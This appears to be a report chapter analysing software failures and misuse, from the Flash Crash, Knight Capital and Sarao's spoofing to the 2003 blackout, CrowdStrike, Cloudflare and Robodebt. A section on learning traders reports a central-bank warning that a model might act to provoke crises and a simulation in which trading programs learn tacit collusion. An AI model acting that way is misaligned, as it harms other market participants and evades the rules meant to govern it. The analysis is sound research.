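At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price, and the E-mini began to recover almost at once.

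The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders before the price could move again. It was too short to stop the program by cutting trading volume, and the program went on to sell its remaining 40,000 contracts while prices were rising. Even in a tightly coupled market, those few seconds were apparently enough to stop the fall, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much as the quantity for sale.

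Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, raise the different possibility that traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, and returned when they could see which ones were out of date. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were reaching the public later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and his co-authors call this idea preliminary, and they accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

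Regulators used the pause as a model for circuit breakers on individual shares, which the SEC approved in June 2010. These stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Halts for the whole market already existed, but the Flash Crash had not triggered them. From 2013, price bands for individual shares replaced the new circuit breakers. The bands showed a weakness on 24 August 2015, when they produced almost 1,300 halts and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. A pause works best if it stops interdependent things at the same time.

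### The dispute over the cause

The market data firm Nanex rejected the regulators' account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises its objection that the selling program waited for buyers to come to it, never sold into existing bids, and made most of its sales after the low. Nanex is right about the timing, since the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the low. But the 35,000 it had sold by then were already more than eight times what the fast traders were prepared to hold. Nanex's claim that the program never sold into existing bids conflicts with the findings of Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen. They had access to the seller's own trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is on offer.

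Menkveld and Yueshen, whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that keeps an asset's price the same across markets. Once arbitrageurs stopped linking the markets, a large seller could reach only the buyers in its own venue. They add in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash. They describe their evidence as suggestive, and it better explains why buyers were missing than what began the selling.

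The role of high-frequency traders is harder to judge. Kirilenko and his colleagues found no significant change in how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices while the market was falling, so a sudden change of strategy probably did not start the crash. Yet their ordinary strategy does little to support prices in a slump. On the three days before the crash, fast traders accounted for 58 per cent of the aggressive buying just before a price rise and 15 per cent just after it. The researchers took this to mean that fast traders were buying at out-of-date prices offered by slower traders. Several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the regulators used an early version of their analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

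*Rock around the Clock* (2014) tests the role of trading speed in a simulated market. Flash crashes, defined as falls of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes, occurred when high-frequency traders were present but not when all traders were slow. The simulation shows that fast trading can produce such crashes under the modellers' rules, but not how much fast trading contributed to the crash on 6 May.

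The regulators' explanation, that a very large order was carried out carelessly in a market with few buyers, still fits the evidence best. Aldrich and his co-authors reached much the same view after examining every order in the E-mini market at millisecond intervals. The sale itself was an accident in the sense used here, because the seller followed a common method and there is no sign that anyone had warned the company of the result.

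### Sarao's false orders

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London, partly from his home in Hounslow. In April 2015 British police arrested him at the request of US prosecutors, who accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. A large false sell order makes it look as though many people want to sell. Other traders lower their prices, and the spoofer buys cheaply and cancels the false order.

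In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted doing this between 2009 and 2014, partly by hand and partly with fixed-rule programs. One program typically placed five sell orders at successive prices above the lowest asking price. When the market moved, it shifted all five, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Another added one contract to an order whenever somebody joined the queue behind it, which sent Sarao's order to the back. He admitted gaining at least $12.87 million from these programs and two manual techniques, and pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

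On 6 May 2010 he switched on the five-order program about 14 times. While it ran, his orders averaged more than 20 per cent of the visible sell side. In a separate settlement that the CFTC (2016) proposed to the court, he admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. He also accepted the allegations in the agency's complaint. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that the complaint claimed his conduct had "directly contributed" to the crash.

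That admission establishes Sarao's guilt, but it is weak evidence about what caused the crash, because he had no special knowledge of why other traders sold. The facts in his criminal plea do not include causing the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found a heavy imbalance of sell orders far from the current price, consistent with his conduct, but they also found that such imbalances had little or no effect on later prices. They think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. He also used the same program on 4 and 5 May, and about 3,650 times in all, without a comparable collapse. By the CFTC's own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

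Someone's program may still have been monitoring those distant orders and withdrawn because of them. Sarao may therefore have slightly weakened an already weak market, but he explains little of the crash. His case is more informative about who can do harm, because software let one man working from home place a fifth of the visible sell orders in one of the world's busiest markets. That would once have required a large firm's money or a place on the trading floor. But his known gain was about $13 million over five years, far below either yardstick for catastrophe.

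### Knight Capital and a typing error in Tokyo

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until 1 August 2012, when it lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was adding code for a new trading service to eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused an old switch. On the missed server, that switch still turned on Power Peg, a fixed-rule function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

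Power Peg split a customer's order into small pieces and sent them to market. It was supposed to stop once the pieces added up to the full order, but Knight had moved the counting code in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it did not stop sending pieces. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 shares and built up unwanted positions worth billions of dollars. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

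Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error and Power Peg. Nobody acted on them because the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Knight also had no automatic control to block orders once its losses or positions became too large, although an SEC rule required such controls. Missing the server was an accident, but trading at that speed without the required limits was closer to recklessness. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for failures of this kind.

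A trader in Tokyo had done similar damage by mistyping an order. On 8 December 2005 a customer of Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share in J-Com, a recruitment company making its stock market debut, for ¥610,000. The trader instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, overriding an on-screen warning. J-Com had only about 14,500 shares. Mizuho lost around ¥40 billion, then worth more than $300 million.

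Mizuho's staff noticed the mistake quickly and tried to cancel, but a bug in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's computers rejected the cancellations. A person made the original error, but software made the loss worse. A court later ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion. In both the J-Com and Knight cases, a firm sent unintended orders and nothing between the firm and the market blocked them. Knight's loss was larger, but not by much, and a check on order size or total exposure would have limited both. The main difference is that Mizuho's staff knew which order was wrong, while Knight's were searching through code as the losses grew.

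### Selling by rule in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a set of rules for selling shares or futures as prices fall, to keep a fund from dropping below a chosen floor. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million holds shares worth three times the difference, or $60 million. If shares fall 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million and its shares $54 million. It may now hold only three times $14 million, or $42 million, in shares, so it must sell $12 million of them into a falling market.

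It hardly matters if one fund does this, but in 1987 funds with tens of billions of dollars were following similar rules, and each fund's sales lowered prices, which led the others to sell. Computers calculated the amounts, but people decided to follow them and placed most of the orders by telephone or on the trading floor. The presidential task force chaired by Nicholas Brady blamed mechanical selling that ignored price. Regulators found almost the same thing in the E-mini market in 2010.

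As in 2010, rule-based selling only partly explains the crash. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that most fell by more than 20 per cent in October 1987, including several where portfolio insurance was rare. But the crash shows that rule-based selling can lower prices and trigger more selling without high-frequency traders, so the Flash Crash caused harm in a way that was not new.

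The 1987 fall took a full trading day and share prices needed about two years to recover, whereas the 2010 fall and recovery both happened within an afternoon. Market-wide circuit breakers date from the reforms after 1987, when their designers could assume that people would have minutes to react. By 2010 only an automatic pause could act in time, so the safeguard needed updating, and the updated version worked.

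### The much larger crisis of 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 took more than a year to unfold and did far more damage than any trading program has. Software played a secondary part, mainly through risk models. Many banks used value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a bad day, calculated largely from recent prices. Suppose a bank limits its estimated loss on such a day to $100 million. If its model estimates that an asset could fall 2 per cent, the bank can hold $5 billion of it. When prices become unstable and the estimate rises to 4 per cent, the bank must sell half. If other banks rely on similar models, they sell too, which makes prices less stable and raises every estimate again, in the same loop as in 1987 but more slowly.

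The models also shared the mistaken assumption that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. People had strong financial reasons not to question it. Lenders sold their loans on and kept little of the risk, and the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, and that regulators and executives had ignored warnings. Much of the crisis came from structural risk, since a cautious banker would have lost business to a bolder one.

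The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2013 that lost output from the 2008 financial crisis could range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. At the top of that range, the crisis meets Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. Knight's loss was below California's $1 billion threshold. The Flash Crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, by CNNMoney's count, but most of it came back the same afternoon and so was not a lasting loss. The worst financial disasters have come from debt and incentives that build up over years, and faster trading programs neither depend on that buildup nor create it.

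### Traders that learn

None of the trading programs above learned from data, but central banks have begun to worry that firms will train similar models on similar data and that these models will then herd, buying and selling at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. The committee also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely.

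The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated behaviour among AI's risks in 2024. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened and asked for stress tests designed around AI. No regulator has yet attributed a market crash to herding by machine-learning models.

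However, when Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments in 2025 with language models in place of people, the models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. They did herd when the instructions guided them towards maximising profit. Language models are general-purpose, so this is only indirect evidence about narrow trading systems, but it suggests that herding depends on what a firm asks its model to do.

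*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) examines a different danger, collusion between trading programs. In its simulated market, a few informed traders know something about an asset's true value, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price. An informed trader who places a large order moves the price towards the true value and so uses up the profit. If all the informed traders place small orders, the price stays wrong for longer and they all earn more, but each is tempted to place slightly larger orders than the rest.

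In the simulation each informed trader is a learning program. It keeps an estimate of how much every possible order will earn in every situation, and after each trade it adjusts that estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just made + discounted value of the best next order)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the program learns. The programs could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. But after many rounds they settled into placing smaller orders and earning higher profits than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative for everyone else.

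Dou and his co-authors found two routes to this result. When random trading was light, the programs learned to trade cautiously while the price looked normal and to threaten aggressive trading for a while if it suggested that another trader had stopped being cautious. When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy for such threats to work, but a flaw in learning had the same effect. If a large order did badly by chance, the program underestimated the value of that order, stopped trying it, and never discovered the mistake. Because all the programs shared this flaw, they all became too cautious. This second route is more troubling because it can occur without sophisticated software, as long as competitors use similar programs.

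The simulation has very few informed traders, uses a simple learning method, and lets the programs practise for an enormous number of rounds in a market whose rules never change. Real markets have many more competitors, and conditions may shift before programs can learn to collude. The study shows that learned collusion is possible, but it gives no evidence that any firm's programs are colluding now.

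Human dealers have done something similar. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The US Justice Department investigated and obtained recordings of traders pressing one another to keep to the convention, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Learned collusion would therefore cause a familiar harm, but the law might not cover it, because American price-fixing law requires an agreement, and programs that each learned on their own to trade less aggressively have not made one. Of the financial cases, learned collusion is the most likely to defeat a safeguard that is working as intended, although so far it has happened only in simulation.

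## One software fault in many places at once

Knight Capital's faulty program ran on one server and mostly harmed Knight itself. Electricity grids and computer networks, however, link thousands of organisations, so a fault at one organisation can affect people who have never heard of it. In the North American blackout of 2003, software let a local failure spread by hiding it from the people who could have contained it. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, software failed on millions of machines at almost the same moment.

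### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, and parts of the United States did not get it back for four days. The failure began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Its control room relied on a fixed-rule program that sounded an alarm whenever a power line or other equipment left its normal state. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), this program stalled at about 2:14 pm while processing a single alarm. Nothing warned the operators that it had stopped, and they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

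At 2:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over as designed, but the program was still stalled after the switch, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The company's IT staff received automatic pages about the servers. They restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its largest power lines to trees it had allowed to grow too tall. Lines failed at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, all while carrying less than their rated load (the first was at 44 per cent). Each failure pushed more electricity onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to overheat and sag. At 4:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected under the extra load. The failure then spread far beyond Ohio, and by 4:13 most of the region had lost power.

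The operators therefore had an hour between the failure of the first line and the failure of Sammis-Star, during which people kept phoning them to report problems. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." But FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarms, so its staff assumed that the trouble was on a neighbouring company's network. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power.

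*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's own reliability council, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations. This goes a little far, since working alarms would probably have changed what happened that afternoon. But FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and the company had no system to warn operators of an alarm failure and gave them no simulator training. FirstEnergy said it had not seen this particular kind of failure before, and its tree-trimming was about average for the industry. The blackout only narrowly counts as an accident in the sense used here.

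The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost between $4 billion and $10 billion in the United States. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, estimate that accidental deaths in New York City rose by 122 per cent during the blackout and deaths from disease by 25 per cent. A later review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, gives the total as about 90 extra deaths. The blackout passes California's monetary threshold and, if statistical estimates count, its threshold for deaths.

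### Blackouts with working alarms

The blackout of 9 November 1965, which cut off 30 million people in much the same region for up to 13 hours, started with a relay, a protective device that disconnects a line when the load passes a set level. Software had no part in starting it. The grid's operators did not know that this relay was set at 375 megawatts. When the load exceeded that level, the relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power from an Ontario generating plant towards Toronto. The other four took up the load and disconnected in turn, all within 2.5 seconds, and the power surge that followed blacked out most of the Northeast.

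No operator could have acted in 2.5 seconds, so better alarms would not have helped. The western blackout of August 1996, which affected 7.5 million people, is more like the Ohio case, although no alarm program stalled. Two lightly loaded lines sagged into trees, and for about an hour operators did not realise that the grid could no longer survive another loss, because nobody had done the studies that would have shown it.

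On 2 July 1996 a blackout spread across the West, and similar conditions returned the next day. An operator near Boise saw the voltage falling and contained the failure by manually cutting off power to some customers. Operators in Ohio did not have that opportunity in 2003 because the program had stalled. The task force counts the breakdown of the control-room computers and the lack of a backup among the new features of the 2003 blackout, but overgrown trees and poorly trained operators had appeared in earlier ones.

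Large blackouts still happen without a failure of this kind. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power for around ten hours. The final report of an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to rising voltage and weaknesses in how the grid controlled it. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. They can then no longer help hold it down, so it rises further and more generators disconnect. The report does not attribute the blackout to AI.

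Officials counted eight deaths from the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Over a full week the Spanish excess is no longer clear, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier Spanish study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 84 extra deaths on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second. Both studies count deaths in the same country over the same days, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent data would be. Still, the toll was probably of the same order of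 magnitude as New York's in the 2003 blackout.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that large organisations install on their computers to detect intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small configuration file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but these included computers that airlines, hospitals and banks needed to operate.

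CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a kind of detection rule that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, when Falcon supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every such rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The company's test rules also had a wildcard there. On 19 July a new rule had a specific criterion in that field, and Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list.

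Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read can stop the whole computer instead of just one program. That part also loads early in start-up, so many machines crashed again when people restarted them, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but it took about ten days for roughly 99 per cent of its Windows installations to come back online.

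Two safeguards missed the error while working as designed. CrowdStrike checked each new file with a validation program, but this program also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification scheme tested each release of the Falcon software with the configuration files current at the time, but CrowdStrike could send out later files without repeating the process. This failure supports a yes to the fourth question better than the blackout does, because several safeguards were missing in the blackout. But the remedy, a staged rollout in which a few machines receive an update first, was neither new nor difficult. CrowdStrike had sent the file to its customers without one. It has since introduced staged rollouts and given customers more control over when they take updates.

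The faulty file contained fixed rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the product's machine-learning models. Parametrix, which models the cost of outages for insurers, estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. If that estimate is roughly right, the losses were several times California's financial threshold.

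### A bot detector's input file

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 involved a learned model. Cloudflare passes requests from visitors to a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks. One of its models scores each request on how likely it is to come from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model bases the score on about 60 traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a configuration file.

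Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of what went wrong:

1. At 11:05, universal time, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see some underlying tables that the system had previously hidden from them.
2. Every five minutes an automatic query asked this database for the list of features. The query did not specify which set of tables to use, so it now returned duplicates.
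3. The resulting file contained more than 200 features. Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network within minutes, as they did with every new version.
4. The software that handles traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. Its programmers had not provided for a longer list, so the software crashed.
5. From about 11:20, visitors to many websites saw an error page.

An older version of the traffic software did not crash, but the model's scoring failed and every request received a zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who had chosen to block bots therefore turned away real visitors.

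The engineers were slow to find the cause because the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so a query produced a good file if it ran on a part that hadn't been changed yet and a bad file if it ran on a part that had. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, which strengthened the suspicion. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the bad files, and by 14:30 an earlier version of the file had restored most traffic.

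An overlong list of banned addresses could have crashed the same software in the same way, so this was not a failure of machine learning. The model had not learned a false pattern, and it mattered only because it needed frequent updates. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so Cloudflare had a good reason to send new features everywhere within minutes. Software with fixed rules also has to keep up with adapting opponents, which is why CrowdStrike hurried out its rules too.

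Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more ways of switching off a faulty feature everywhere. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company.

### The arithmetic of monoculture

Suppose that each of *n* firms has its own system, that each system fails on a given day with probability *p*, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all the firms fail together is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p<sup>n</sup>*. If they all use one shared system, the chance is simply *p*. With five firms and a failure probability of 0.01, the results are:

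| | Five separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that at least one firm fails** | 4.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| **Chance that all five fail** | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| **Average number of firms failing** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Sharing software makes it 100 million times more likely that all five firms will fail together, but it does not change the average number of firms that fail, and days with no failures become more common. Monoculture is therefore worse only if five simultaneous failures do more than five times the harm of one. In infrastructure they often do. When one airline's computers stop, its passengers can book with another airline, but they can't if every airline's computers have stopped.

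The benefit of separate systems is also smaller than the table suggests, because real systems are seldom independent. Suppose the five firms buy different security products, but all five products depend on one component that fails with probability 0.001. The chance of a total failure is then about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10 billion. A firm that wants protection has to check what its supplier shares with the other firms' suppliers.

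There is also a fair argument for sharing a supplier, because a large one can afford better engineers than five small ones. Few hospitals, for example, could write a better intrusion detector than CrowdStrike's. If the large supplier's system fails one day in 500 instead of one in 100, the average number of failures drops by four-fifths.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing breaks down. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human assessors, whose errors are independent of other firms' errors, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. They proved that the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, yet the firms together can make worse hires than if they had all used human assessors.

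In a small example loosely based on their model, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is outstanding, and chance decides which firm picks first. When human assessors rank the candidates, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. When the algorithm ranks them, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.45, so the algorithm makes slightly fewer mistakes.

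| | Both use their own assessors | Both use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A ranking puts the outstanding candidate first** | 57.1 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| **One of the two firms hires her** | 88.4 per cent | 87.7 per cent |

If the algorithm wrongly ranks the outstanding candidate last, both firms pass her over. With separate assessors, the second firm may notice what the first one missed. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its own assessors. When its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the outstanding candidate 43.9 per cent of the time if it also uses the algorithm and 43.0 per cent of the time if it uses people.

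The loss in this example is less than one percentage point, and it disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. The theorem shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. Still, it applies to learned models that work as intended, and testing each firm's model separately would not reveal the effect, as with the banks' shared risk models before 2008.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Attackers have deliberately used both routes. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. The operators, like FirstEnergy's staff, trusted screens that no longer matched the equipment. Outside analysts think Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The attackers needed detailed knowledge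 of one secret plant, which few groups outside a government could have obtained.

NotPetya spread much more widely. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used. It wiped computers there and spread through corporate networks to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The attackers took part of their method from a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, so a less skilled group might later do something similar.

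Neither attack needed a learned model. NotPetya's victims had installed software from a supplier they trusted. So had CrowdStrike's customers, who lost billions of dollars because of an ordinary mistake. The size of the harm seems to depend more on control of a widely used update channel than on the sophistication of the software. A $10 billion loss is still a thousandth of what Bostrom and Cirkovic require for a global catastrophe.

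## Welfare systems that issue wrong decisions in bulk

CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped computers from working, so people noticed it within minutes. A faulty rule in a welfare agency can go unnoticed for much longer because each mistake reaches one household as an ordinary-looking letter. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed false debts from benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, using fixed-rule software whose arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand.

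### How Robodebt calculated a debt

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how Robodebt compared the two records:

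1. The department took a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. The software divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging.
3. It compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that the declaration was correct.
5. If the person could not provide it, the department demanded repayment.

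Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no earnings while on benefits. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual earnings per fortnight** | A$2,000 | A$0 |
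| **Earnings after averaging** | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would entitle her to only A$50. She would then appear to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department often added, brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

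Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she had a job. But she claimed no benefit in those fortnights, so this error does not offset the first.

The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It also works for the shop worker if her employer gives the exact dates of her job, because the department often averaged over the period the employer had stated. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, according to the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme (in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The letter invited people to confirm that the total was right, and some did so without knowing that this would lead to a debt.

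Irregular earnings are common among people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, writes in The Conversation that pay varied between pay periods for about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers in 2014. The software also had bugs, such as counting a job twice when two records gave the employer's name differently, but the shop worker would still have had a false debt if every bug had been fixed.

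### The reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department used averaging only "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the commission's report, as quoted in LSJ. Computers already compared tax and benefit records, and compliance officers then examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide exact pay records.

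Robodebt dropped most of that work. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists, but the department now treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. People needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

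Many people never responded, some because the letter went to an old address. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent made contact, so the commission concluded that about 60 per cent of cases could end in probably inaccurate debts at full scale. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

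From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. The number of people it challenged therefore rose roughly fiftyfold, though the number of cases it settled may not have risen as much, because a notice is not a completed review. Reviewing the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan would have taken 43 years at the old rate.

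Software could find discrepancies with little labour, but the department could turn so many more of them into debts only because it had stopped checking them. If checking a file properly takes an officer one day, checking 20,000 files a week would take 4,000 officers. Even without those checks, the department underestimated the work, and the online system functioned so badly that it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

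The department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. A clerk could therefore have sent the shop worker the same false demand. This is the closest comparison for Robodebt, because the same department applied much the same rule without automating the work.

### Five years of legal warnings

The law required the department to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

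The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, after newspapers had reported many false debts. The Department of Social Services obtained new internal advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", though the advice cited no supporting law. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials falsely said that the scheme had changed since the 2014 warning. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

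Meanwhile, tribunals cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied but neither appealed nor changed its method, and these first-level decisions were not published. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice said the method was unlawful, but nobody asked the firm to finalise the advice. The department stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser had agreed with the critics.

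The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The first had intentionally misled colleagues at the other department in 2015, and the second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission made no such finding against the other four people, who included Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because important admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

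Robodebt had a legitimate aim, since some recipients had been overpaid and a government may recover public money. But the department knew of the legal problem before the scheme started and of the false debts by early 2017, so Robodebt counts as misuse through recklessness.

### Refunds, settlements and deaths

The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Estimates of the number affected are higher. Bill Shorten, the minister then responsible, spoke of 433,000 victims (The New Daily, 2023), and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. The refund figure is the safest minimum because it counts people from whom the government had taken money.

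A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. The claimants reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. A court approved the new settlement in June 2026 (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). The company that funded the case has since taken a dispute over the payout to the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). About 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

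Whether Robodebt passes California's $1 billion threshold depends on what counts as a loss. The A$2.4 billion is worth about US$1.6 billion, but the money taken from recipients was worth less than US$500 million.

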